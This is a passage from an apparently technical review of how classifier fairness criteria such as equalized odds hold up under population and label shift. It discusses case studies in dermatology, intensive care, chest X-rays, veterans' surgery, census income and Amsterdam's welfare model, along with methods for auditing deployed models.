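If the hospital knows how often its labels are wrong, and the label errors are independent of the model's errors, it can correct the measured rates. It first calculates the true prevalence from the recorded one, using the same formula that estimates prevalence from a selection rate. For B this gives (0.305 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 30%. It then calculates what share of the recorded cases and of the recorded non-cases are truly ill, and solves two equations for the true TPR and FPR. The result is sensitive to the assumed label error rates. If the hospital assumes that the reference standard mislabels 3% of healthy people but the real figure is 5%, the corrected TPRs are 68% in A and 76% in B, so more than half of the false gap remains.

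The labels' error rates are often unknown, and Lu and colleagues estimate them along with the other unknowns. Their latent class model treats the true condition as unobserved and both tests as imperfect measures of it. One population is not enough, because two yes-or-no tests sort people into four cells, which give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each test. Each further population adds three proportions and only one new unknown, its prevalence, as long as the tests' error rates stay the same. Lu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the error rates vary around a common average. With 100 simulated studies, the adjustment removed the association that label errors had created. They caution that handling several biases at once would need a more complicated model.

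If an auditor of equalized odds treats groups A and B as two populations with the same error rates, the audit assumes the equality it is supposed to test. Combining several hospitals or years within one group avoids this, but assumes that the group's error rates are similar across them. If the mix of cases changed from year to year, the model could attribute the change to bad labels.

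## What happened when classifiers met real changes in population

Asiaee and Aryan proved their theorem but checked it only on data built to satisfy its assumptions. The theorem also implies that if a group's TPR or FPR changes by more than chance allows, while the model, threshold and label accuracy stay the same, then the features of that group's cases or non-cases must have changed. A study that follows one model across hospitals or years can therefore show that group-wise label shift failed, even if the study wasn't designed to test it.

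It is harder to show that the distribution of features given label and group stayed the same than to show that it changed. Error rates can stay the same because several changes cancel out, or seem to because the study is too small to detect a difference. The gap between two groups' error rates is even weaker evidence, because it stays the same when both rates rise by the same amount. Most field studies report gaps, some also report each group's rates, and few test whether the distribution itself changed. *KAISEN* (2026) reports that most audits of clinical risk models examine a model at a single point in time.

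### A test for each part of a shift

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested the assumption directly. They describe a change of population with a variable S, which is 0 for people in the source and 1 for people in the target. Different properties of a model carry over under different conditions:

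| What carries over | Condition that guarantees it |
|---|---|
| The equalized odds gap | Given label and group, the model's inputs do not depend on S |
| The demographic parity gap | Given group, the inputs do not depend on S |
| The chance of a wrong prediction for people with given inputs | Given the inputs, the label does not depend on S |

The condition in the first row is group-wise label shift in another notation, and the one in the last row is covariate shift. Schrouff and colleagues credit these conditions to earlier work. Their own contribution is a procedure for finding out which parts of the data depend on S. It begins with a causal graph of the task. For each variable in the graph, it tests whether the variable's distribution, given its direct causes, differs between source and target. If the variable is a photograph of a rash, and its causes are the diagnosis and the patient's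 age and sex, the test has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell source patients from target patients by diagnosis, age and sex alone.
2. Use its output to weight the patients, so that every combination of diagnosis, age and sex counts equally in both populations.
3. Reduce each photograph to a few numbers, such as the outputs of a diagnostic model trained on the source.
4. Compare the weighted averages of these numbers, and repeat the comparison on many random resamples.

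The weights prevent a change in the mix of patients from looking like a change in the disease. Suppose that in both countries a model gives younger psoriasis patients an average score of 0.6 and older ones 0.4. If half of the source patients but only 30% of the target patients are young, the unweighted averages are 0.50 and 0.46. With equal weight on each age group, both averages are 0.50.

The test can miss the changes that matter most for equalized odds. If the scores in the target were 0.4 for younger patients and 0.6 for older ones, the weighted average would still be 0.50, even though the two groups had moved in opposite directions. Running the test separately in each group would avoid this. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the test's power depends on the number and quality of the samples, so it can identify parts of the data that have changed but cannot show that the rest are stable.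 When they compared random halves of the same data, the test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. It detected the changes they had created by altering the number of younger patients with one condition.

### Skin conditions in the United States and Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues applied the procedure to a model that uses photographs to identify 26 skin conditions, plus a category for everything else. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two American states, then tested it on 1,924 other American cases and 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American cases and 12.86 on the Colombian ones.

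Nearly everything tested differed between the American and Colombian data. The median age was 40 in the American data and 44 in the Colombian, though the sex ratio was similar. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed significantly in frequency. The photographs also differed between the two datasets for patients with the same diagnosis, age and sex. For example, women over 65 with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless skin growth, had a median of three photographs per case in the American data and five in the Colombian.

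The photograph result is direct evidence against group-wise label shift, but it does not explain the whole 12.86-point gap. Accuracy also depends on which conditions people have, and the mix of conditions changed too. Schrouff and colleagues do not report how much of the gap comes from each cause.

### Intensive care units in one hospital

Populations can differ even within one hospital. The second model that Schrouff and colleagues studied used the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. All the data came from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The source population was 17,641 patients in its medical, surgical and trauma units, and the target population was 10,442 patients in its two heart units.

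The original model had an accuracy gap of about seven points between age groups in both populations. They then adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the source. The equalized odds gap here is the largest difference between age groups in the average prediction, averaged over patients with long and short stays:

| | Source, after adjustment | Target, before adjustment | Target, after adjustment |
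|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Largest accuracy gap between age groups | 0.8 points | About 7 points | 11.4 points |

The adjustment tripled the gap in the heart units, whereas under group-wise label shift the gap would have stayed close to zero. A likely reason is that the original gaps were similar in size but differed in direction. Patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the source and at an advantage in the target. For example, if their TPR was five points too low in the source and five points too high in the target, raising it by five points would close the gap in the source but double it in the target.

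The heart patients were older, and 65% were men, compared with 50% in the general units. Among patients of the same age and sex, five of 30 other illnesses differed in frequency, and treatments differed even after accounting for those illnesses. The tests found no further change in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay once they had accounted for everything earlier in the causal graph. Equalized odds requires conditioning on length of stay, which the tests did not do. But if vascular disease is more common in heart patients of a given age and sex, it will generally also be more common in heart patients than in other patients who stay equally long.

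Schrouff and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to the reason for admission, which was not one of the model's inputs. One proposed remedy is to use only inputs that satisfy the condition for fairness to carry over, but in this case that would have left no inputs.

### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Radiology models often have different error rates at a new hospital. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that specificity fell by up to 24% on outside data, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests. These figures pool all patients, so they do not show whether the gap in error rates between groups changed.

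Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did compare groups in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. In one test, they trained a model on X-rays from CheXpert, the Stanford collection that Makar and D'Amour had used, and applied it to MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston. The study had 222,792 CheXpert images and 357,167 MIMIC-CXR images. The model predicted whether an X-ray showed no abnormality, so a false positive was a patient whose abnormality the model missed. The FPR was higher on the Boston images than on the Stanford images, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The rate for women was 0.1 points below that for men on the Stanford images and 3.2 points above it on the Boston images.

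Both error rates and the gap between them changed, but this is not clear evidence that X-rays of people with the same diagnosis and sex differed between the datasets. Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset to maximize a score that combines PPV and TPR. Such a threshold usually flags more people when the outcome is more common. X-rays with no abnormality made up 10% of the Stanford collection and 40% of the Boston one, so a new threshold could have raised both FPRs, and by different amounts, even under group-wise label shift. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, attributes the change in FPRs to a shift in the model's operating point, its position on the ROC curve.

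In a larger experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether the fairest models in the source were also the fairest elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston images and tested them on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In eight of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic trait they examined, models with smaller gaps in Boston also tended to have smaller gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of at least 0.5. The correlation was 0.98 for gaps between age groups in diagnosing fluid around the lungs. It was positive but weak in three combinations and negative in the other five. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

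Even a correlation of 0.98 means only that the models kept almost the same ranking, not that the gaps stayed the same size. Across 42 comparisons, choosing the models whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps on the outside data than choosing the models with the smallest gaps in Boston.

Yang and colleagues also tested which distributions had changed. They found that the images and the prevalence of each diagnosis differed significantly between collections, overall and for most demographic groups. But they did not compare images from patients in the same group with the same diagnosis. If effusions become more common among women, the distribution of women's X-rays changes even if each diagnosis looks the same as before. These tests therefore cannot distinguish group-wise label shift from a change in how the diseases look.

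### Ten years of surgery on American veterans

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed unchanged models for a decade. They used 172,345 operations at Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2013 to build and test three models, which predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then applied the models to 1,567,321 operations from 2014 to 2023. The original test data gave these differences in percentage points:

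| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, Black minus White patients | 5.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| FPR, Black minus White patients | −2.0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| TPR, women minus men | 8.6 | −13.8 | −17.9 |
| FPR, women minus men | −12.5 | −11.4 | −9.3 |

The models were close to equalized odds by race but far from it by sex. None of the three differences in true positive rate by race was statistically significant, and neither was the difference by sex for death.

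In the readmission model, the racial gaps stayed stable over ten years, even though the model became less accurate overall. In the pneumonia model, the false positive rate rose in both racial groups but faster among Black patients, and the racial gap widened. The gap in false positive rates between women and men widened in all three models.

The published patient characteristics also show that features changed among patients of the same sex and outcome. The share of patients with complicated high blood pressure, one of the models' inputs, rose from 5.9% in 2013 to 10.5% in the later years. Over the same period, the share of women rose from 7.6% to 9.3%, and the share with pneumonia stayed at 2.3%. Changes in the mix of sexes and outcomes could therefore have added only about two points. The remaining rise of more than two points must have occurred among patients of the same sex and pneumonia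 outcome. Group-wise label shift therefore did not hold for the pneumonia model's inputs, whether patients became sicker or doctors recorded the condition more often.

Davis and colleagues also tested versions of the models that they recalibrated on data from all patients together whenever calibration got worse. They recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Recalibration returned the FPR gap between the sexes to near its original size for readmission and partly reduced its growth for death. For pneumonia, it made no difference to that gap and did not close the new racial gap. Recalibrating scores without changing their order has the same effect on flags as moving a common threshold, so there was no reason to expect it to equalize the groups' error rates.

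Even this very large study contains little information about TPRs for women. Each quarter included about 3,700 operations on women, with fewer than 90 cases of pneumonia. A TPR measured on 90 cases has a standard error of about five percentage points.

Small samples can also make a gap seem to grow when researchers ignore its direction. Ceross and Zhu (2026) calculate in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that if the true rate is 50% in two groups of 500 and 2,000 people, the measured absolute gap averages about two percentage points. A target sample smaller than the source sample will therefore tend to show a larger gap even if nothing has changed. Davis and colleagues avoided this bias by keeping the sign of each difference.

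### Income and health insurance across American states

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) created prediction tasks from the American Community Survey for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. One task, with 1,664,500 people in 2018, was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. When they trained a model on one state and tested it on the other 49, its accuracy and its demographic parity gap between racial groups could each rise or fall. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in one state often failed to satisfy it in another.

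Time made much less difference. A national model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its demographic parity gap (the difference in selection rates between groups) barely changed, with or without a fairness adjustment. Ding and colleagues report similar patterns for other fairness criteria. But a stable gap in selection rates is only indirect evidence about error rates. Four years is a short time, and these years included no sudden change like an epidemic.

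For their comparison of TPRs by race over a longer period, they trained a separate model for each year, so it does not show how a fixed classifier's error rates change. The TPR was 11.5 points higher for White people than for Black people in 1994 data and 14.8 points higher in 2018 data. The meaning of the label had also changed, because an income of $50,000 put someone in roughly the top quarter of earners in 1994, while about 37% of the people in the 2018 task earned more than that. When wages rise, a fixed dollar threshold can add borderline cases, just as a lower cut-off for diabetes can.

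*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) gives a more direct example of equal TPRs. Its models predicted whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. The researchers trained each model on 20,000 Californians and tested it on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California, and repeated this 100 times. For their own fairness method, a test at the 5% level rejected equal TPRs for men and women in 4.9% of the 800 comparisons, about the rate expected by chance if the TPRs were equal.

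A single comparison of this size could easily miss a gap of a few points. If 1,500 of the 5,000 people had public insurance, half of them women, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.6 points. But if the true gap had been 2.6 points everywhere, about 17% of the tests should have rejected equality. The result is therefore good evidence that equal opportunity roughly held across these states. It does not cover FPRs or show that the distribution of features given label and sex stayed the same. In the income models of Taturyan and colleagues, also trained on Californians, TPRs within racial groups appeared to vary between states.

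### A welfare model in Amsterdam

In 2023, Amsterdam used a model called Smart Check on real welfare applications and measured the results by group. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the figures and published them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city had trained the model on past investigations. The model used 15 features to predict whether an application deserved investigation, and flagged those that scored above 0.56.

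Among applicants who did not deserve investigation, the first version of the model flagged 43.9% of those without Dutch citizenship and 25.9% of those with it. The city then reweighted the training data by whether applicants had a Western nationality, which nearly removed the difference it was trying to correct.

When the city used the new version on all incoming applications, the error rates differed again, but in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than foreign ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports says this pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the City of Amsterdam lists it as April to July in the Dutch government's algorithm register.

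The city's preferred measure was not the FPR. It divided the number of people flagged by mistake by the size of the whole group, which gives

false positive share = (1 − μ) × FPR.

This share changes with prevalence even if the FPR does not. For the first version, it was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones, a ratio of 1.3, while the ratio of the FPRs was 1.7. The ratios differ because 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones did not deserve investigation. If the city had made the share equal for the two groups, the FPR would still have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants.

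The reversal in the pilot therefore does not establish how the FPRs changed, and it could have several causes. The city's labels marked more than half of the training cases as deserving investigation, whereas its caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. The training data covered people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, but the pilot covered everyone who applied. The labels also depended on the judgement of individual investigators. The published results include no test of whether applicants with the same label and nationality had the same features as before, so they cannot separate these explanations. The pilot also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and the city abandoned it in November 2023.

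## Checking the assumption in a deployed classifier

Most studies of real population changes could not identify which kind of change had occurred, but a hospital that plans ahead can learn more. It can start with its new patients' scores, which it gets long before their diagnoses.

### What scores without diagnoses can show

Suppose the hospital sorts group B's scores into three bands, with the high band starting at the threshold. The table gives the percentage of patients in each band in the source population, and two possible results for the target population:

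| Group B | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients, source | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Healthy patients, source | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| All patients, source | 64 | 19 | 17 |
| All patients, target, first possibility | 52 | 17 | 31 |
| All patients, target, second possibility | 37 | 32 | 31 |

Under group-wise label shift, the first two rows stay the same and only the proportions of ill and healthy patients change. The new distribution of scores must therefore be a mixture of the two old ones:

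q(s | g) = μ′ p(s | Y = 1, g) + (1 − μ′) p(s | Y = 0, g),

where μ′ is the new prevalence. The first possibility fits a prevalence of 30%, since 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 70 = 52, and the other two bands work out in the same way. The second fits no prevalence at all. Any mixture would put between 10% and 20% of patients in the middle band, and here 32% are in it.

The hospital can run the same check by using the formula to estimate prevalence from the selection rate at each of two cut-offs. Under the first possibility, the share of patients in the high band gives an estimate of 30%, and so does the share in the middle and high bands combined. Under the second, the two estimates are 30% and 55%.

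*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) uses the same mixture equation to study how well prevalence can be estimated. The distributions for the labels have to be linearly independent, which for two labels means that the two distributions differ.

Small discrepancies can easily arise by chance. If the hospital measured the old distributions on 100 ill and 900 healthy patients and has 1,000 new patients, chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when the middle band's share differs from the predicted share by more than about three percentage points.

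A failed check also does not prove that equalized odds has failed. Suppose prevalence in the second case is 30% and a harmless infection has given many healthy patients a faint pattern on their scans, which moves their scores from the low band to the middle one. Healthy patients are now split 49% low, 41% middle and 10% high. The TPR is still 80% and the FPR still 10%, because nobody has crossed the threshold. But if healthy patients' scores are distributed as before, at least 47% of the group must be ill to leave so few people in the low band, and the TPR can be no higher than 55%. The hospital needs diagnoses to tell which explanation is correct.

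### Why a passed check is not proof

The first possibility fits group-wise label shift perfectly, but it fits other explanations just as well:

| What happened in group B | Prevalence | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only prevalence changed | 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| More healthy patients have high scores | 10% | 80% | 26% | 26% |
| The mix of scores changed, and each band carries the same risk as before | 16% | 90% | 20% | 47% |

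All three produce the same scores. If group A still has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, equalized odds holds only in the first row. More bands would not help, because the hospital can always divide the patients in each band between ill and healthy in more than one way. Using the original features instead would not help either, for the same reason. Data without labels can refute group-wise label shift but cannot confirm it. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) likewise concludes that assumptions of this kind "cannot be verified without target labels".

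A hospital can draw only limited conclusions from automatic drift alarms. Lipton and colleagues proposed detecting a change in prevalence by comparing the distribution of a model's outputs in the source and target populations. This is easier than comparing whole X-rays because the output can be a single number per patient. But the test assumes that the distribution of features given the label stays the same. Without that assumption, an alarm shows that the scores have changed, but not whether prevalence has.

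An independent estimate of prevalence would narrow the possibilities. If a health survey found that 30% of group B had the disease, that would rule out the second and third rows. The error rates would still be uncertain, because a TPR of 66% and an FPR of 16% also give a selection rate of 31% at that prevalence.

Diagnoses of flagged patients, which many hospitals already collect because a flag leads to a follow-up test, narrow the three explanations further. The explanations predict very different PPVs, so the 310 flagged patients in every 1,000 would easily be enough to distinguish them. But these diagnoses don't reveal missed cases. Suppose 400 patients in B are ill, and the model flags 240 of them along with 70 of the 600 healthy patients. The selection rate is still 31% and the PPV still 77%, as the theorem predicts, but the TPR has fallen to 60%. To discover this drop, the hospital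 has to test some of the patients the model did not flag.

### How many diagnoses it takes

If the hospital diagnoses 1,000 patients in a group with a prevalence of 10%, it measures the TPR on only 100 people. A TPR of 80% then has a 95% margin of error of about ±8 points. An FPR of 10%, measured on the other 900 people, has a margin of about ±2 points. If both groups are this size, the margin for the difference between their TPRs is about ±11 points, so an audit could easily miss a gap that matters.

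The hospital needs about 290 ill patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between TPRs of 80% and 70%, and about 1,090 for a gap between 80% and 75%. At a prevalence of 10%, finding 290 ill patients means diagnosing about 2,900 patients in each group. A hospital that sees 250 patients from a group each month would take almost a year to reach that number, and the error rates could change again in the meantime.

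Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, found that a model's fairness measures varied widely between random samples, although neither the model nor the population had changed. For each of eight datasets, they trained one model, drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people, and calculated the fairness measures on each sample. The variation was especially large for a dataset of home-equity loan applications.

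A hospital that already diagnoses everyone it flags can estimate the TPR by testing only a random sample of the rest. In group B after the shift, 690 of every 1,000 patients are unflagged, and 60 of those are ill. If the hospital tests a fifth of the 690, it should find about 12 cases, each representing five in the full group. It then estimates the TPR as 240/(240 + 60), or 80%, with a margin of about ±9 points. This takes 138 tests instead of 690. Most of the uncertainty comes from finding so few missed cases, so testing more unflagged patients is the best way to reduce it.

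### Labels that arrive late or depend on the decision

Early diagnoses can give a misleading TPR if some cases take longer to confirm than others. In the earlier example, half the cases are severe, the model flags severe cases more often than mild ones, and the TPR is 77.5%. If doctors have confirmed 90% of the severe cases but only 30% of the mild ones after three months, the TPR among confirmed cases is 86%. If the hospital compares this with the TPR from a complete set of diagnoses at the source, it will wrongly conclude that the model has improved.

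The hospital can wait until every patient has had the same length of follow-up. If that takes too long, it can compare three-month results in the target population with three-month results in the source. This works only if doctors confirm each kind of case as quickly in the target population as they did in the source. A new rapid test, or a backlog in one clinic, would make the comparison invalid.

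The decision can also determine who gets a label. A lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it cannot calculate either error rate from its own records. It can approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject and give them extra weight, as the hospital does with unflagged patients. The lender loses money when these applicants default, and the same approach may be unacceptable where a mistake could cause serious harm. Reweighting past records is cheaper, but as Kallus and Zhou noted, it assumes that past decisions depended only on recorded features.

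A further difficulty arises when a flag leads to an action that prevents the outcome. Suppose the model predicts a complication rather than detecting an existing disease, and treatment prevents half of the complications in flagged patients. The model still flags 80% of the people who would have had the complication and 10% of those who would not. These are the recorded results per 1,000 patients:

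| | Group A, 10% would have the complication | Group B, 30% would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded complications | 60, of whom 40 flagged | 180, of whom 120 flagged |
| No recorded complication | 940, of whom 130 flagged | 820, of whom 190 flagged |
| Recorded TPR | 67% | 67% |
| Recorded FPR | 14% | 23% |

The model makes the same errors in both groups, but an auditor would report a false positive rate nine points higher in B than in A, because the extra "false positives" are mostly patients whom the treatment helped. To correct for this, the hospital needs to know how well the treatment works, ideally from a randomized trial.

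### Missing information about groups

Asiaee and Aryan list as a limitation that their method requires data on group membership in the target population. Almost every check described here requires the same data, but many organizations do not record race or ethnicity, and some guess it from surnames or addresses.

Wrong guesses about patients' group membership usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose the actual true positive rates (TPRs) are 80% in A and 60% in B, each group has 100 ill patients, and the guesses are right 85% of the time in both. The measured TPRs are 77% and 63%, so the 20-point gap appears to be 14 points. If the number of ill patients in B then triples, the measured gap falls to 12 points, because a larger share of the ill patients assigned to A are from B. An auditor would see a small improvement in fairness even though neither group's actual error rates changed.

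This calculation assumes that, among ill patients in a group, the model flags those whose group was guessed wrongly as often as those whose group was guessed correctly. That may be false. If the guess relies on addresses, for example, it will tend to be wrong for people who live outside their group's usual neighbourhoods, and they may differ from the rest of their group in income or health. A smaller audit in which patients state their own group can therefore be more informative than a large one based on guesses.

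### Guarantees when the assumption is only roughly true

Group-wise label shift rarely holds exactly. Several researchers have tried to calculate how unfair a model could become if the population changed by no more than a given amount.

The bound in Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, divides people into four cells by group and label. In words, it is

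target gap ≤ source gap + ½ × (sum of the four cells' distances) + sampling term + λ.

The gap is the difference between the groups' false positive rates plus the difference between their false negative rates, so it cannot exceed 2. A cell's distance measures how well rules from a chosen family can separate its source members from its target members. The last term, λ, is the total error of the single model that does best across all the cells in both populations.

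The bound weights each cell equally, however few people it contains. Schumann and colleagues point out that ordinary methods for adapting a model to a new population compare the populations as wholes, so they can overlook a large change in a small minority. They use the bound to design a training method that tries to make source and target data look alike within each cell.

As a guarantee for a deployed model, it is much less useful. It requires samples from all four cells in the target, and anyone who has those can measure the target error rates directly. The sampling term is also huge. For m people per cell, a family of rules with complexity d (its VC dimension) and a 5% risk of error, it is

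16 × √[(2d log(2m) + log 40) / m].

With 1,000 people in each cell and d = 1, this comes to about 2.2, more than the largest possible gap. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 3.6 million people per cell. Measuring the TPR directly on 1,000 ill patients gives a margin of about ±2.5 points.

Chen and colleagues do not need labels from the target. Instead, the user supplies a limit on how far each group's distribution may move, and the bound gives the greatest unfairness possible within those limits. Under group-wise label shift, the bound for equalized odds is trivial because the violation does not change. For demographic parity with two groups, it is

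target gap ≤ source gap + Σ B_g |TPR_g − FPR_g|,

where B_g is the most that prevalence may change in group g. If the hospital allows no change in A and 20 points in B, the limit is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points, which is exactly what happened. If it allows 20 points in both groups, the limit is 28 points, although the gap would be zero if both prevalences rose by 20 points. The bound ignores the direction of each change, so it is loose when the groups move together.

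The demographic parity bound for covariate shift uses the ratio of each kind of person's share of the group in the target population to their share in the source population. In the earlier lending example, the low-risk share of the group halved and the high-risk share tripled. Under the bound, the gap in selection rates could grow by at most 23 percentage points, and the gap grew by 20.

Equal opportunity is harder to check under covariate shift. If the user can establish a range for each group's true positive rate (TPR), the ends of those ranges determine the largest possible gap. For example, if A's TPR must be between 75% and 85% and B's between 70% and 90%, the gap cannot exceed 15 points. Chen and colleagues derive such ranges in an appendix by treating the mix of features as a vector that can move only a limited distance. They concede that the result is not an easily interpreted formula.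 Their method also allows some impossible mixes, in which a kind of person has a negative share, so the true range may be narrower.

They tested their bounds on about 1.6 million records from the American Community Survey, with income above $50,000 as the outcome and sex as the group. A test of which variables had shifted suggested that differences between states were closer to covariate shift and changes from 2014 to 2018 were closer to label shift. Between states, the equalized odds bound was above the actual violation, as an upper bound should be, and was tightest for accurate classifiers, while the demographic parity bound was useful only for some thresholds. Over time, the demographic parity bound was too high but of the right order of magnitude. They did not test whether equalized odds held over time, which is the most relevant prediction, and relied instead on the theory that label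 shift preserves it.

The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the limits. A hospital can base them on how much its population changed in past years, but an epidemic may change the population more than anything in those years did. Chen and colleagues also warn that a combination of label shift and covariate shift cannot be handled by simply adding their two bounds.

More recent papers make different assumptions about what can change. The guarantee of Taturyan and colleagues covers any change in the mix of groups, provided that the distribution of features given label and group stays fixed. Asiaee and Aryan bound the error in estimating the demographic parity gap from unlabelled data. In their artificial data, about 500 patients per group from the target population were enough for their algorithm to bring that gap below 0.05. They leave approximate stability to future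 work.

Ehyaei and colleagues address approximate stability by keeping the share of people in each combination of group and label fixed, and limiting how far the features within each combination can move. In the simplest version, the limit applies to each person, so the worst case depends only on people close to the threshold. If 4% of A's ill patients are close enough to drop below it and 6% of B's are close enough to rise above it, the difference between the groups' TPRs can change by up to 10 percentage points.

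This version also works when prevalence changes, because the TPR depends only on the distribution of features among a group's ill patients. If the permitted distance is zero, the gap cannot change, so this version extends the invariance theorem. The calculation uses only source data, but the user has to choose the distance. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that labels and groups are recorded correctly and that the model does not use group membership.

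They also give a simpler limit that needs less information. The limit is the share of all patients near the threshold divided by the share in the smaller of the two cells being compared. In the source, A's ill patients are 100 of 2,000, or 5%. If 1% of all patients are near the threshold, the TPR gap could grow by as much as 1/5, or 20 percentage points, because all of those patients might be ill members of A. The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups.

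### What to record and what to watch

Many of these checks are impossible if the hospital kept only its source TPRs and FPRs. At release, it should save the exact model, thresholds and input processing, and the full distribution of scores for each combination of group and label. It should also record how doctors made the diagnoses, how long that took, and how many cases were severe or mild. It should include the number of patients behind each figure so that a later auditor can tell a real change from noise.

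After release, the hospital can check each group's selection rate and score distribution every month and repeat the mixture check. It can calculate PPV as flagged patients receive diagnoses. A continuing random sample of unflagged patients provides the missed cases, and the hospital can calculate TPRs whenever it has enough of them. It should also keep a dated list of changes in equipment, referral rules and diagnostic criteria, because these often explain a sudden jump in the measurements.

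Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the hospital runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every month for a year, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changes. Sequential tests avoid this by controlling the error rate over the whole series. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) develops one that combines labelled data with predictions for unlabelled people, but the hospital can use it to attribute a change to prevalence only if the distribution of features given the label stays fixed. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a test of whether a proposed correction is consistent with incoming data. This test does not measure the size of the shift, so the hospital would still need a separate estimate of prevalence.

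Once the hospital has a labelled sample from the target, two comparisons within each group help to identify the change. It can compare the scores of patients with the same diagnosis, and the share who are ill among patients with the same score:

| Change | Scores of patients with the same diagnosis | Share ill at the same score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | Same as before | Changes in line with prevalence | Correct the displayed risks, keep thresholds that give equal error rates, and plan for a different number of flags |
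| Distribution of risk | Different | Same as before | Leave the displayed risks alone, recalculate the error rates, and decide whether the new gap is a reason to change thresholds |
| Types of case | Different overall, but the same within each type | Usually different | Find the types the model misses, add a second test or better inputs for them, and then reset the thresholds |
| Labels | Appear different from the date of the new definition or test | Appears different from the same date | Relabel a sample from both periods in the same way before changing the model |

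A hospital that confuses the first two rows will overcorrect its risk estimates, like the lender that mistook covariate shift for label shift. Under the third explanation above, doctors would see a risk of 77% for patients in the high band when the true risk is still 47%.

When labels change because of new diagnostic criteria, the measured error rates jump, but the distribution of scores in the whole group stays the same because the criteria do not affect a fixed model's scores. If several changes happen together, the hospital should deal with the labels first, since every other comparison in the table depends on them. It can then compare error rates within each type of case before deciding whether to move a threshold.
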